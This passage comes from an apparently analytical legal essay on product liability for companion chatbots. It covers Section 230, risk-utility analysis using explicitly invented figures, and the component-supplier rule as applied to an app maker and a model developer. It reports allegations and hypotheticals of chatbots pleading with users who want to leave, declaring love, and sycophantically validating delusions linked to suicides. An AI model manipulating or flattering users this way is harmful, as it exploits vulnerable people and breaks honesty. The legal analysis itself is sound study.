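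An age check is a design feature, and a court can describe both the lack of one and the remedy without reading any conversations. Judges Conway and Gonzalez Rogers both allowed claims over age checks. Such a claim would not help the user in the example, who is 19 and would have passed the check.

B's pleading farewell is harder to classify. The user's lawyers would call it an obstacle to leaving, like the seven or so buttons and 30-day wait allegedly required to delete a Facebook account, which Gonzalez Rogers let the plaintiffs challenge. B could delete the instruction without changing the rest of the conversation, and the expert's replay showed that nearly all the pleas would then stop. B would answer that a plea is a line of dialogue. Perry's cliffhanger comparison fits well, since the farewell that kept people longest in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues was one in which the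 chatbot had one more thing to say. But a novel's cliffhanger is the same for every reader, while B's chatbot pleads with a particular person who has just said they want to stop. That difference is probably enough for a judge who follows Conway, but probably not for one who follows Perry.

Goldman's objection is strongest against a claim about the persona's declaration of love, because the declaration affects the user through its meaning and removing it changes what the chatbot expresses. The lawyers could call the declaration a fault in post-training, since M's model sometimes declares love even without the persona, but a claim about the words themselves would be more natural. Conway allowed such a claim under Florida's law against deceptive trade practices, because the characters had allegedly insisted that they were real people.

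The tracing evidence could give the firm that planned a harmful feature a stronger speech defence than the firm whose training produced one by accident. Perry protected Roblox's algorithms because people had built them to produce the words and images they intended. B meant its chatbot to plead and be romantic, so B can say that it was expressing something. Nobody at M wrote the declarations of love, which makes them look more like the automated output in Barrett's question. The user's lawyers could respond that a plea to keep a paying subscriber is commercial speech, which gets less protection. The family suing Roblox failed with a similar argument because their injuries did not come from its marketing, but the user's injury allegedly came partly from the pleas.

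### The Section 230 defence

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 has been the main legal defence for social media companies. To use it, a defendant has to show that it provides or uses an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that another "information content provider" supplied the information, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*. A chatbot company usually fails on the last requirement because its own model wrote the reply. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote the statute, said in 2023 that it would be no defence when ChatGPT creates illegal content, according to Reason. A person interviewed by Fortune (2025) noted that Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 in *Garcia*.

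Rulings in 2026 point the same way. In *Bouck v. Meta*, a court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because its generative AI had allegedly helped to write the advertisements at issue, according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). The plaintiffs later lost because federal securities law overrode their claims. A firm that writes its own content weakens its Section 230 defence but strengthens its First Amendment defence, because it has a better claim to be speaking. Crowell & Moring's *Gaming Addiction Litigation* describes this trade-off for game developers.

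When two firms build the chatbot, each could try to revive the defence by attributing the chatbot's words to the other. B could say that M's model supplied the words and B only published them. M could say that B's prompt and the user's messages produced them. The usual answer is the Ninth Circuit's test, under which a service loses immunity if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. B did so when it told the chatbot to plead. B's argument is less far-fetched for the flattery, because M's training contributed to it and B can say it did nothing to cause it. Someone might also argue that the chatbot is itself the other "provider". The law professor Eugene Volokh, quoted in Reason, warns that immunity for an AI's libels would leave the victim with no one to sue.

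Appeals courts have so far ruled only on social media. On 10 April 2026, Massachusetts's highest court held that Section 230 did not bar the state's suit over Instagram, because the alleged harm came from the platform's design, not from what it published (Mealey's, *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit*, 2026). According to the law firm Benesch, the judges also questioned Gonzalez Rogers's decision to dismiss some of the design claims. Goldman complained that little of Section 230 might be left in Massachusetts (*With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026).

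In August the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's and TikTok's appeals from the California litigation because it did not yet have jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Tosses Appeals Of Orders Partly Denying Dismissal* (2026). Some coverage described this as a defeat for the companies' Section 230 defence, but the court did not decide whether the statute covers design claims, as The Next Web explained in *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230*.

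### Models sold only through an API

Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), described the core issue as whether the language model behind Character.AI is a defective product. Conway's holding was narrower. She identified the app as the product and allowed the component claim against Google without asking whether a model is itself a product. Character Technologies ran both the model and the app, so the difference hardly mattered to its liability, but it matters a great deal to M, which has never sold the user anything.

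M can argue that it sells a service, because it bills for use and never hands over a copy. The 1998 restatement defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially, but it includes other things if their distribution and use are similar enough. One example is electricity, which power companies also sell by metered use without giving the customer an object to take away. M likewise supplies the same model to many customers, who cannot inspect its training or correct it.

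Electricity, however, is the same for everyone, while a chatbot writes something different each time. In May 2026, Google asked a federal court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that chatbots' "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The argument is good against a claim over a single reply but weaker against a claim over a stable tendency, such as the growing affection that M's testers saw before release.

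An open-weight developer hands over a copy of the model, which looks more like selling goods. But if it charges nothing, it can argue that it did not distribute the model commercially.

The cases against OpenAI in California's state courts have grown to at least 50, according to MLex, but they may not settle whether a model rented through an API is a product. OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, so a judge could call ChatGPT a product without ruling on models that other firms rent. Until a court decides, pleading negligence as well as strict liability matters most against M, because a ruling that an API is a service could otherwise remove M from the case before anyone has seen its test results.

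## Applying the risk-utility test to each firm's design choices

If a court treats B's app, and perhaps M's model, as a product, the user's lawyers still have to show that the product's design was defective. The injury alone doesn't prove this. Kitchen knives cut people every day, but no court calls them defective for being sharp. A judge or jury has to separate the dangers that come with a useful product from those the maker should have removed.

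### The tests for a defective design

Section 2(b) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) contains the risk-utility test that many states use. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff has to prove both. In practice, the plaintiff's expert names a specific change, such as deleting a line from a system prompt, and tries to show that the harm it would have prevented outweighs its expense and any loss of usefulness to users.

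The jury weighs only the proposed design change, so it does not have to decide whether companion chatbots are good for people overall. The Restatement's commentary leaves room for courts to find a design defective without an alternative design if the product is extremely dangerous and almost useless, such as a toy gun that fires hard pellets. A family might argue that a romantic chatbot for 12-year-olds fits this description. The argument is much weaker for adults, because many adults want romantic chatbots.

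California puts more of the burden of proof on the maker. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a worker was hurt while operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground and blamed its lack of safety features, including outriggers to steady it. The California Supreme Court held that once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, reasoning that the maker holds most of the technical evidence. The court also allowed the jury to judge the design with hindsight, whereas the restatement counts only foreseeable risks.

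The *Barker* court listed five factors for the jury: how serious the danger is, how likely it is, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and the consumer. The Restatement's commentary adds the warnings that came with the product and what buyers expected of it. For software, judges look at similar choices under newer names. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) lists warnings, defaults, safeguards, foreseeable misuse and alternative designs.

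*Barker* also kept a consumer-expectations test, under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. This test doesn't require anyone to weigh risks against benefits or propose an alternative design. The same court narrowed it in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), after a car's wheel broke loose in a collision and injured the driver's ankles. Ordinary drivers don't know how a car's frame should behave in such a crash, so the court reserved the test for cases where jurors can judge a design's safety from everyday experience.

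*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* describes how the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, have pleaded this test against OpenAI. It suits their claim, since most people can say without an expert's help that a chatbot should not encourage a teenager to die. It is less useful against M, because the user in the example has never seen M's model and has no expectations about how a firm should train one. B's customers do have expectations, but since B sells a romantic companion, they may expect declarations of love. The user's lawyers would therefore rely mainly on the risk-utility test against M and could try both tests against B.

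### The ChatGPT cases as a baseline

Because OpenAI is an integrated firm, plaintiffs can propose a change at any layer of ChatGPT. That makes the coordinated California cases, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), a useful baseline. In a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP), one judge manages similar suits from several counties.

Judge Stephen Murphy granted coordination on 3 February 2026 in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI had supported the request. Adam Raine's father opposed it, as did First County Bank, whose suit concerns Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman killed by her son. Adams's heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified the son's paranoid delusions and directed them at his mother, according to Fortune (2025). They are also suing Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, but OpenAI supplied both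 the model and the app, so suing Microsoft does not separate the two.

The petition for coordination covered eight suits. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, all adults, allege that ChatGPT caused delusions. Murphy's order added four more suits, including the bank's. By 1 December 2026 the total was 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

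#### The alleged defects

The plaintiffs in all eight original suits blame GPT-4o for deaths or injuries in or after April 2025. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a review by the law firm McGuireWoods, describes one of the complaints, over the death of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin. His parents allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after the upgrade to GPT-4o.

In a memorandum supporting the petition, the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency through heightened sycophancy, human-like mannerisms, a memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details", a tendency to prolong conversations, and round-the-clock availability that could replace human company. They also alleged that OpenAI released the product without reasonable safety testing or guardrails.

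These features will probably fare differently under the risk-utility test. Sycophancy is the hardest to defend, because few users would say they benefit from a chatbot that agrees with their delusions. Memory is easier to defend because it helps people who return to the same project each week, and the evidence that it deepens attachment is weak. Round-the-clock availability is easier still, since closing ChatGPT at night would inconvenience users and leave some distressed people with nobody to talk to. Plaintiffs would do better to propose a narrower change, such as a prompt to take a break after several hours.

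Missing safeguards may be the plaintiffs' best claim, because they can point to an alternative that OpenAI already uses. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the Raines allege that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations, directed Adam to help and flagged his messages for human review, and that it blocks requests for copyrighted material with the same technology. The comparison is good evidence that intervention is feasible but weaker evidence that it would be accurate, because a request for song lyrics is easier to recognise than a suicidal crisis. A filter that ends conversations too readily would cut off people who are grieving or writing a novel, and human review means strangers read private messages. A jury would have to weigh those drawbacks against the deaths these safeguards might have prevented.

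A suit from October 2026 depends even more on safeguards. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, alleges that ChatGPT became a philosophy mentor to his 15-year-old son, Mathias, and introduced dark ideas without being asked. According to Focal News, he also alleges that the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, Habib says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If the influence was that quick, a remedy for slow attachment, such as limiting memory, might not have helped Mathias, but an age limit or a crisis filter might have.

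#### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings, the National Law Review notes. A victim's widow is contesting a free-speech defence in separate federal litigation over the Florida State University shooting, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The National Law Review article also suggests that a defendant could challenge the test itself by arguing that a plaintiff cannot redesign something nobody can explain. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative model chooses certain words.

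Under this argument, plaintiffs would have to prove more than the law requires. A plaintiff has to show that a safer design was feasible and would have worked, and an expert can show that by comparing how two versions behave. OpenAI made much the same comparison when it withdrew its sycophantic update, and it didn't have to explain every sentence that version had produced. The withdrawal doesn't settle the plaintiffs' cases, however, because anyone hurt months later has to show that the version OpenAI went back to was defective too.

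#### Rulings and trial dates

No judge in the coordinated cases has yet ruled on whether ChatGPT is defective. Murphy's order paused the suits until a coordination judge took over, and barred further argument over whether the complaints were legally sufficient. At that stage the court in the Raines' case had not decided duty, defect or causation, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs in August 2026. Neither order, as published or reported, sets a trial date. At the start of December the two sides still disputed whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

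The federal suit over a man who killed his mother is proceeding separately because Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to pause it, the Daily Journal reported. In California's state courts, plaintiffs in strict liability cases may show the jury what a maker changed after the injury, as the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). Federal evidence rules mostly forbid this. A safeguard that OpenAI added after a death could therefore be admitted as evidence of a safer design in San Francisco's state court but excluded from the federal trial.

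Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026, in their own states' courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to make users dependent. Their main charge, though, is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about its products. They can win on that charge without proposing an alternative design, so the suits may do little to clarify how the risk-utility test applies to a chatbot.

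### Separating the app from the model

In a case against one firm, the jury can consider the cheapest fix at any layer. When two firms are involved, it has to consider what each could have changed and how that change would have affected everyone who uses that firm's product. B's app has only companion users, while M's model also serves people who draft contracts, write code, practise a language or ask an airline about lost luggage.

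The same feature, such as the declarations of love, can therefore fail the test in the app and pass it in the model. If B stops them, its own users lose something they may or may not miss. If M trains its model never to express love, a novelist can't use it to write a proposal scene and a game studio can't use it for a romantic character, although neither has hurt anyone.

Besides retraining the model or doing nothing, M could add a companion setting to its API. When B switched it on, the model would stay friendly but avoid declaring love or endorsing everything the user says. The setting would not affect the novelist. M knew or could have known that it was needed, because B had described its business when it signed up. The plaintiff's lawyers should look for this sort of option, because a developer can usually answer a proposal to retrain the model by pointing to the effect on all its other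 customers.

### The example app in numbers

The following figures are invented and cover one year. B's app has 1 million users, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a relational injury that costs $300,000 on average, so the expected harm is ten injuries costing $3 million. Deleting the pleading farewell would prevent five of them, avoiding $1.5 million in harm, and would cost B $0.4 million for testing and for monitoring the replies. M's companion setting would prevent the other five and cost M $1 million. Retraining the model for all 50 million people who use it through any app would prevent the same five injuries as the setting but cost $5 million, including the work itself and the usefulness that M's other customers would lose.

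| Change | Firm | Cost | Harm avoided in B's app | Leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the pleading farewell | B | $0.4 million | $1.5 million | Fails the test |
| Offer a companion setting | M | $1 million | $1.5 million | Fails the test |
| Retrain the model for everyone | M | $5 million | $1.5 million, the same harm as the setting | Passes the test |

Both firms' omissions fail the risk-utility test, B's by a wide margin and M's by a smaller one. M's decision not to retrain passes. On these figures, the affection in M's general model is therefore not a defect, but the lack of a setting to reduce it is. Each firm can be liable for its own omission, because the test does not require the jury to choose the worse of the two.

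Now suppose M had offered the setting and B had left it off. B's app would fail the test if switching the setting on costs very little. M's model would probably pass, but only if M had been open with B. New York's highest court considered a similar choice in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), in which a reversing school bus hit a driver in a bus yard. The manufacturer had offered a reversing alarm as an option, and the bus company had declined it. The court protected manufacturers in that position if the buyer knows the product and the option well, the product is reasonably safe without the option in some normal uses, and the buyer can weigh the risk in its own circumstances.

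M would satisfy the condition about normal uses, because its model does not need a companion setting to answer questions about luggage. B also knows its own users better than M does. But M never told its customers that the model grew more affectionate in long conversations. Customers who didn't know about that risk could not sensibly decide whether to turn on a protection against it.

#### How sensitive the result is

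The result for retraining depends on how many companion apps use M's model, because the table counts only injuries in B's app. On the invented figures, retraining would avoid $1.50 of harm per companion user each year, so it would pay for itself once M's model served about 3.3 million companion users at the same risk. If M has several customers like B, its lawyers can't rely on the $5 million figure alone. They would do better to argue that a single setting protects all of those users for less, but that argument also implies that M should have built the setting.

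The chance of injury matters even more, and nobody has measured it. The coordinated suits can't be used to calculate a rate because they involve only people who had already been hurt. If the true risk were 1 in 150,000, the harm prevented by the companion setting would equal its cost. At any lower risk, M would be right to leave the setting out. B's farewell would still fail the test until the risk fell to about 1 in 375,000. Expert evidence that the rate lies between those two figures could therefore clear M and leave B liable.

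The difference between California's rule and the restatement matters when the risk is uncertain. Suppose experts can only place the risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000. In California, M must prove that its design's benefits outweigh its risks, so the uncertainty counts against M once the user has shown that the design caused the injury. In a state that follows the restatement, the user must prove that the missing setting made the model unreasonably unsafe, so the uncertainty counts against the user. B loses under either rule because the farewell fails the test at both ends of the range.

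The firms hold most of the evidence that would narrow the range, including safety tests, complaints and records of session lengths. Chambers points out that a defendant may have to disclose its design decisions and internal testing before trial even if it eventually wins on the law. Those documents may help M's defense if M measured the risk and found it small, but they will probably hurt it if M's testers noticed the growing affection and nobody followed up.

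### Errors that change the result

#### Counting the same avoided harm twice

The harm avoided by the three changes in the table adds up to $4.5 million, more than the $3 million the app causes, because the setting and the retraining prevent the same five injuries. A jury can count those injuries once. After M adds the setting, retraining still costs $5 million but prevents no further harm in B's app.

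Overlaps can be harder to see when different firms would make the changes. The example assumes that the farewell and the affection cause separate injuries. A real user hears both from the same chatbot, and M might well train its companion setting to refuse to plead. Suppose either change alone would still prevent five injuries, but two of the five are the same. Together they would prevent eight injuries, worth $2.4 million. If B had already deleted the farewell, M's setting would prevent only three more, worth $0.9 million. That is less than the $1 million the setting costs, so M's omission would pass the test.

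M's lawyers would argue that the jury should assume B had behaved properly, since B's fix is so cheap. The user's lawyers would reply that B did not, and that M's model was running in the app as B had built it. The user probably has the better argument in a claim for this injury, because the test concerns the product that hurt the person, and M could see the pleading in the text that passed through its servers. But M's argument makes some economic sense, because if B reliably deleted the farewell, the extra $1 million for M's setting would be slightly more than the harm it prevented.

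#### Ignoring the benefits to lonely users

The companion setting would make the chatbot less affectionate, and some users would miss that. Suppose 100,000 of B's users would each lose comfort worth $6 a year to them. This adds $0.6 million to the cost of the setting, for a total of $1.6 million. That exceeds the $1.5 million of harm the setting would avoid, so M's omission of it passes the risk-utility test. A plaintiff who leaves out the lost comfort therefore overstates the case against M.

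The comfort may also prevent injuries. The woman in the study by Nguyen and colleagues credited her chatbot partner with helping to keep her alive. If a less warm chatbot led to two new injuries among isolated users, the setting would prevent three injuries overall instead of five. Under the restatement's commentary, courts should consider the product's overall safety, so each new injury counts as much as each one prevented.

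M would still need evidence of these benefits, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues found no improvement in people's emotional or social health. B is in a worse position because, although its app may comfort many lonely people, deleting the farewell leaves that comfort in place. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, enjoyment did not explain why people stayed after a manipulative reply. The pleading would pass the risk-utility test only if users valued it at more than $1.1 million a year, or $1.10 each.

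#### Treating engagement revenue as utility

Lost subscription revenue doesn't count as a cost of the change, even if the pleading farewell keeps subscribers who bring B $2 million a year. Under the restatement's commentary, the effect on a company's earnings is not a factor, and the five factors in *Barker* don't include the maker's lost sales either. Counting the $2 million would raise the cost of the change from $0.4 million to $2.4 million, more than the $1.5 million of avoided harm. That revenue comes from users, who lose what B gains unless they are getting something worth the money.

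When a subscriber stays because the chatbot is good company, a jury should count that as a benefit to the user. Time spent in the app is a poor measure of this benefit. De Freitas and colleagues found that most people who keep writing after a chatbot responds manipulatively to their goodbye still want to leave.

M's figures can also include lost revenue in a less obvious way. M charges by the amount of text, so a setting that shortens conversations reduces its income. If $0.3 million of M's $1 million estimate turns out to be lost API fees, the proper cost is $0.7 million, and M's omission of the setting fails the risk-utility test by a wider margin. Engineering and testing costs belong in the estimate because customers ultimately pay for them. The user's lawyers should ask for a breakdown of every cost estimate before they argue about the total.

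A firm that does this arithmetic in advance should expect a jury to see it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim, after evidence that Ford knew the Pinto's fuel tank was dangerous and passed over inexpensive fixes. B's comparison of its two goodbyes would look similarly bad, because B recorded how much longer people stayed but not what happened to them.

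## Deciding when the model developer is liable for another firm's app

On the invented figures, the pleading farewell made B's app defective, and the lack of a companion setting made M's model defective. But the user never dealt with M, which supplied one part of a product that B designed and sold. Under product liability law's separate rule for such suppliers, M is responsible for defects in its own model, but it is responsible for what B built with the model only if M had a substantial part in building it.

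### The component rule

Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third)* covers component suppliers, firms whose parts go into another firm's finished product. A supplier is liable if its part is defective and the defect causes the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. A supplier that sells a sound part and has no role in the product's design is not liable, even if its customer builds something dangerous.

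In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), McArthur Davis reached into a metal press at a microwave-oven factory to clear scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. Each Komatsu press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the line when broken. But the factory's layout put a robot in the path of the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that curtain off. Davis's own expert criticised the line as a whole, not the press. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu. A federal appeals court then asked the Tennessee Supreme Court what state law was, and the Tennessee court adopted § 5, noting that every court to face the issue had accepted the doctrine.

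The usual argument for the rule is that without it, a supplier would have to bear the cost of hiring experts in each customer's business and second-guess products it had no role in developing. That argument applies well to a model developer with thousands of customers.

According to the Restatement's commentary, a supplier substantially participates if the customer invites it to design a part specifically for the product or to help alter the product so that the part fits, or if it plays a substantial role in choosing which part to use. Building a part to the customer's specifications is not enough, and neither is technical service or advice by itself. M would not become a participant by answering B's questions about how to use the API.

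In California, the user would have to prove that one of the two situations applies, even though lawyers call the rule a defence, according to the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (2025). In Florida, where *Garcia* arose, an appeals court quoted § 5 in 2002 when it revived a claim against a component maker, and Judge Conway relied on that decision.

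### How *Garcia* applied the rule to Google

Google argued that Character.AI contained no proprietary Google part and that Google had not substantially participated in integrating one. Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected both arguments at the pleading stage after considering the model's origin, the technology Google had shared and the computing power it had supplied.

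Garcia alleged that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google". Conway held that Google had not supplied a component if Garcia meant only that the founders had used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. Conway compared this to *Levine v. Wyeth*, in which the court rejected a plaintiff's argument that drug companies had supplied a component to a generic manufacturer because the manufacturer had used a label identical to theirs. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design of Character.AI, which Conway considered more than publishing something that others could copy.

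On participation, Conway relied mainly on the cloud computing that Google provided. From May 2023 Google supplied the specialised chips that ran Character.AI's model, and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. Garcia alleged that without the chips Character.AI "wouldn't be a product". Conway found this involvement sufficient and contrasted it with *Bearint v. Johnson Controls*, where the defendant had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. The court there held that this was not substantial participation, because most parts are meant to work inside a finished product.

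The contrast is not very convincing. A car would not be a usable product without seats either, and the seat maker had worked on the design with its customer. Renting out servers looks more like the technical services that the Restatement's commentary excludes. It also does not show that Google integrated a model into anything, because a company can run its own model on another company's chips. The allegation about intellectual property is a better basis for the ruling, though Garcia would have had to show which technology Google contributed and what that technology did in the app.

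The cloud partnership began about a month after Sewell downloaded the app, so Google's chips could have been running the model for most of the time he used it. The licence deal and the rehiring of the founders came about five months after his death, so they cannot have shaped the app he used, though they may help to show how close the companies were.

Garcia also had to allege that integrating the component made the app defective. She pointed to the model's human-like manner, which allegedly led Sewell to read too much into its replies. Google employees had raised the same concern about language models before the founders left.

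The ruling establishes very little about what Google did, because Conway had to treat the complaint's factual allegations as true. Summaries can present these allegations as established facts. For example, *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) states that Google "substantially participated in integrating its models", which was only Garcia's allegation.

Google also objected that five of the eight claims against it treated all the defendants as a single entity. Conway let the complaint stand but called it "not a model of clarity". Lawyers suing M and B would be wise to describe each firm's conduct separately, because § 5 requires them to show what each firm did. They can use the tracing evidence to do this.

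### Aiding and abetting

Garcia's second theory, aiding and abetting, did not require Google to have supplied any part of the app. A firm can be liable on this theory if someone else commits a wrong and the firm knows about it and gives substantial help. The theory matters for M mostly because it could make M liable for the pleading farewell, which B wrote.

The firm must actually know of the wrong. Carelessness or even recklessness in failing to notice it is not enough. Conway illustrated this with bank fraud cases. A bank that overlooks odd transactions on a customer's account lacks the necessary knowledge. But a court allowed a claim against Wells Fargo over a Ponzi scheme because the bank's own fraud investigator had allegedly examined the accounts and quickly concluded that something unusual was happening.

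Conway put Google in the second group. Garcia alleged that Google's internal reports had revealed defects in LaMDA and that Character.AI was built on LaMDA. Google objected that nobody can knowingly assist a product liability violation, because product liability requires no knowledge of a defect. Conway answered that a plaintiff can still prove that the helper knew of the defect.

The weak point is the inference that Google knew of problems in Character.AI because it knew of them in LaMDA. Goldman observed on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog that the judge could not consider, at that stage, what Google had done about the concerns after 2021 or what Character Technologies had changed after its founders left Google. If either firm had addressed the concerns, Google might have believed that the product was safe. Google could also have known that an unreleased model had a problem without knowing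 that another company's app still had it two years later.

To decide whether a firm's help was substantial, courts consider how much it helped, for how long, its relationship with the wrongdoer and its state of mind. Google relied on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that the Islamic State's use of social media platforms did not by itself mean the companies had aided a terrorist attack by the group. Anyone could use those platforms, and their algorithms treated the group's posts like any other content. Conway distinguished Google's cloud service because only sophisticated customers could obtain it and Google had allegedly tailored it to Character Technologies' needs.

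M's ordinary API is closer to Twitter's service, because any app builder can sign up for it and B gets the same model as everybody else. It is also doubtful that M knows about B's instruction to plead, since the instruction passing through M's servers and being logged does not mean that M's staff are aware of it. The case for holding M liable would be stronger if an employee reviewed B's account after complaints, read the instruction and understood what it was doing to users, and M then gave B special technical support. Those facts would resemble both the Wells Fargo case and the allegations against Google.

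### Sheet metal or a finished engine

Older decisions gave particularly strong protection to suppliers of raw materials and general-purpose parts. In *Artiglio v. General Electric Co* (1998), the California Court of Appeal protected a supplier of silicone used in breast implants, reasoning that firms selling versatile goods such as chains, valves and gravel cannot become experts in everything their customers make. The court considered whether the material was inherently dangerous, whether the buyer altered it significantly, whether the supplier helped design the end product, and whether the buyer could discover and disclose the hazards. The claim was for negligence, so the user's lawyers cannot assume that a negligence claim would avoid this protection.

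The protection does not cover defective materials or defective finished parts. Fischer (2002), a law professor, cites an older restatement's example of a supplier of coffee beans contaminated with arsenic, who would be liable for the poisoning even though raw-material suppliers seldom are. In *Jimenez v. Superior Court* (2002), homeowners sued window manufacturers over leaking windows in mass-produced houses. According to the law firm Robins Kaplan, the California Supreme Court held that the manufacturers could be strictly liable for damage to the rest of the house.

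M would compare its model to sheet metal, which can be made into many products. The same model drafts contracts and answers questions about lost luggage, and it acts as a romantic companion in B's app because B instructs it to. M could cite *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996), a New Jersey case discussed in *The Buck Stops Here*, a Florida Bar Journal article. A metal fabricator built a tank to a customer's specifications, with holes for safety devices, and the tank was installed in a larger system without the devices. The court held that the fabricator had no duty to attach them or to warn the system's users. M would argue that B likewise had to add whatever safeguards a companion app needs.

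The user's lawyers would compare the model to an engine because, unlike sheet metal, it comes with trained behaviour that B cannot redesign. In the expert's replay, 35 of 100 replies contained declarations of love even without B's persona. *Zaza* is also a poor match because that fabricator followed someone else's design and left holes for the missing safety devices. M designed its own model and gave B no comparable setting to switch on, although B could have filtered the replies.

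The engine is the better comparison, but it helps the user only by establishing that the model has a design of its own, which a plaintiff can attack under the risk-utility test. Courts also protect the makers of finished machines, such as Komatsu's presses, if the machine itself is sound. In a suit over deaths blamed on a generator, the trial court treated the company that made only the engine as a component supplier with no duty to warn, according to the Fifth Circuit opinion in the appeal. In *Bostrom Seating v. Crane Carrier* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court refused to make a seat manufacturer reimburse a truck manufacturer after a rollover, because the injured driver's own expert had testified that the seat was not defective.

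Unlike a supplier of metal or engines, M keeps running the model after the sale. It processes every message and could see B's system prompt, so it could learn how B uses the model without the factory visit a parts supplier would need. This weakens the usual argument that a supplier cannot supervise its buyers, but reading the traffic of thousands of apps would still be expensive and would expose users' private conversations to another company.

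#### Whether the app transforms the model

California law gives the user another argument. In *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties* (2016), a foundry worker blamed his lung disease on fumes and dust from products that suppliers had sold to the foundry. According to the Judicial Council of California, the component parts doctrine protects a supplier whose material the buyer turns into a different end product. It does not apply if the supplied product itself causes the injury when used as the supplier intended.

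The user's lawyers could argue that B hardly transforms M's model. B's system prompt leaves the model's parameters untouched, M knew that B wanted a companion, and the words that affected the user came straight from the model. On this view, the user was injured by M's product in its intended use, much as the foundry worker was. M would reply that a persona, months of memory and a subscription interface turn a general text service into a different product. This reply is fairly strong for the farewell, which nearly disappeared when the expert deleted B's instruction, but weaker for the flattery, which B only passed on.

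M may also have trouble showing that its model is not inherently dangerous. In a case about mineral spirits, the California Court of Appeal (2015) reversed a judgment for a distributor that had not shown this about its product. A language model is not dangerous in the way a solvent is, since most people use one without harm. But M may have to produce its own test results to show this if it wants a judge to dismiss the claim against it before trial.

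### The four supply arrangements

An integrated firm such as OpenAI cannot use the component rule against its own users, because no other firm designed the app. In those cases, the rule matters only for outside suppliers and investors.

When the app builder is a spun-out firm, most of the dispute is about facts. The larger company may have written early versions of the model, lent engineers or designed systems for the app, and any of these could amount to substantial participation. Owning shares or licensing the model afterwards would count for much less. The user's lawyers should therefore look for code, model files and emails between engineers before they examine the financial ties between the companies.

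When an app builder rents a model through an API, the developer is liable for defects in its own model but ordinarily not for the customer's prompt. It is less clear whether hosting makes the developer a participant in the app's design. If supplying the computing power an app depends on is enough, as Conway's reasoning suggests, nearly every API developer participates in the design of nearly every customer's app. The commentary's exclusion of technical services would then have almost no effect. A court would do better to look for work that the developer did specifically for that customer.

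The developer of an open-weight model has supplied a component even though it hosts nothing. M might cite Conway's remark about public technology, but she was discussing an app built with similar methods, not one that runs a copy of the published model. Section 5 covers firms in the business of selling "or otherwise distributing" components, so it may apply even if the developer publishes the model for free. However, participation is unlikely because the developer may never have heard of the app. If the app builder trained away the model's caution, the developer can also argue that the model was sound when it was published.

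### The facts that move the result for M

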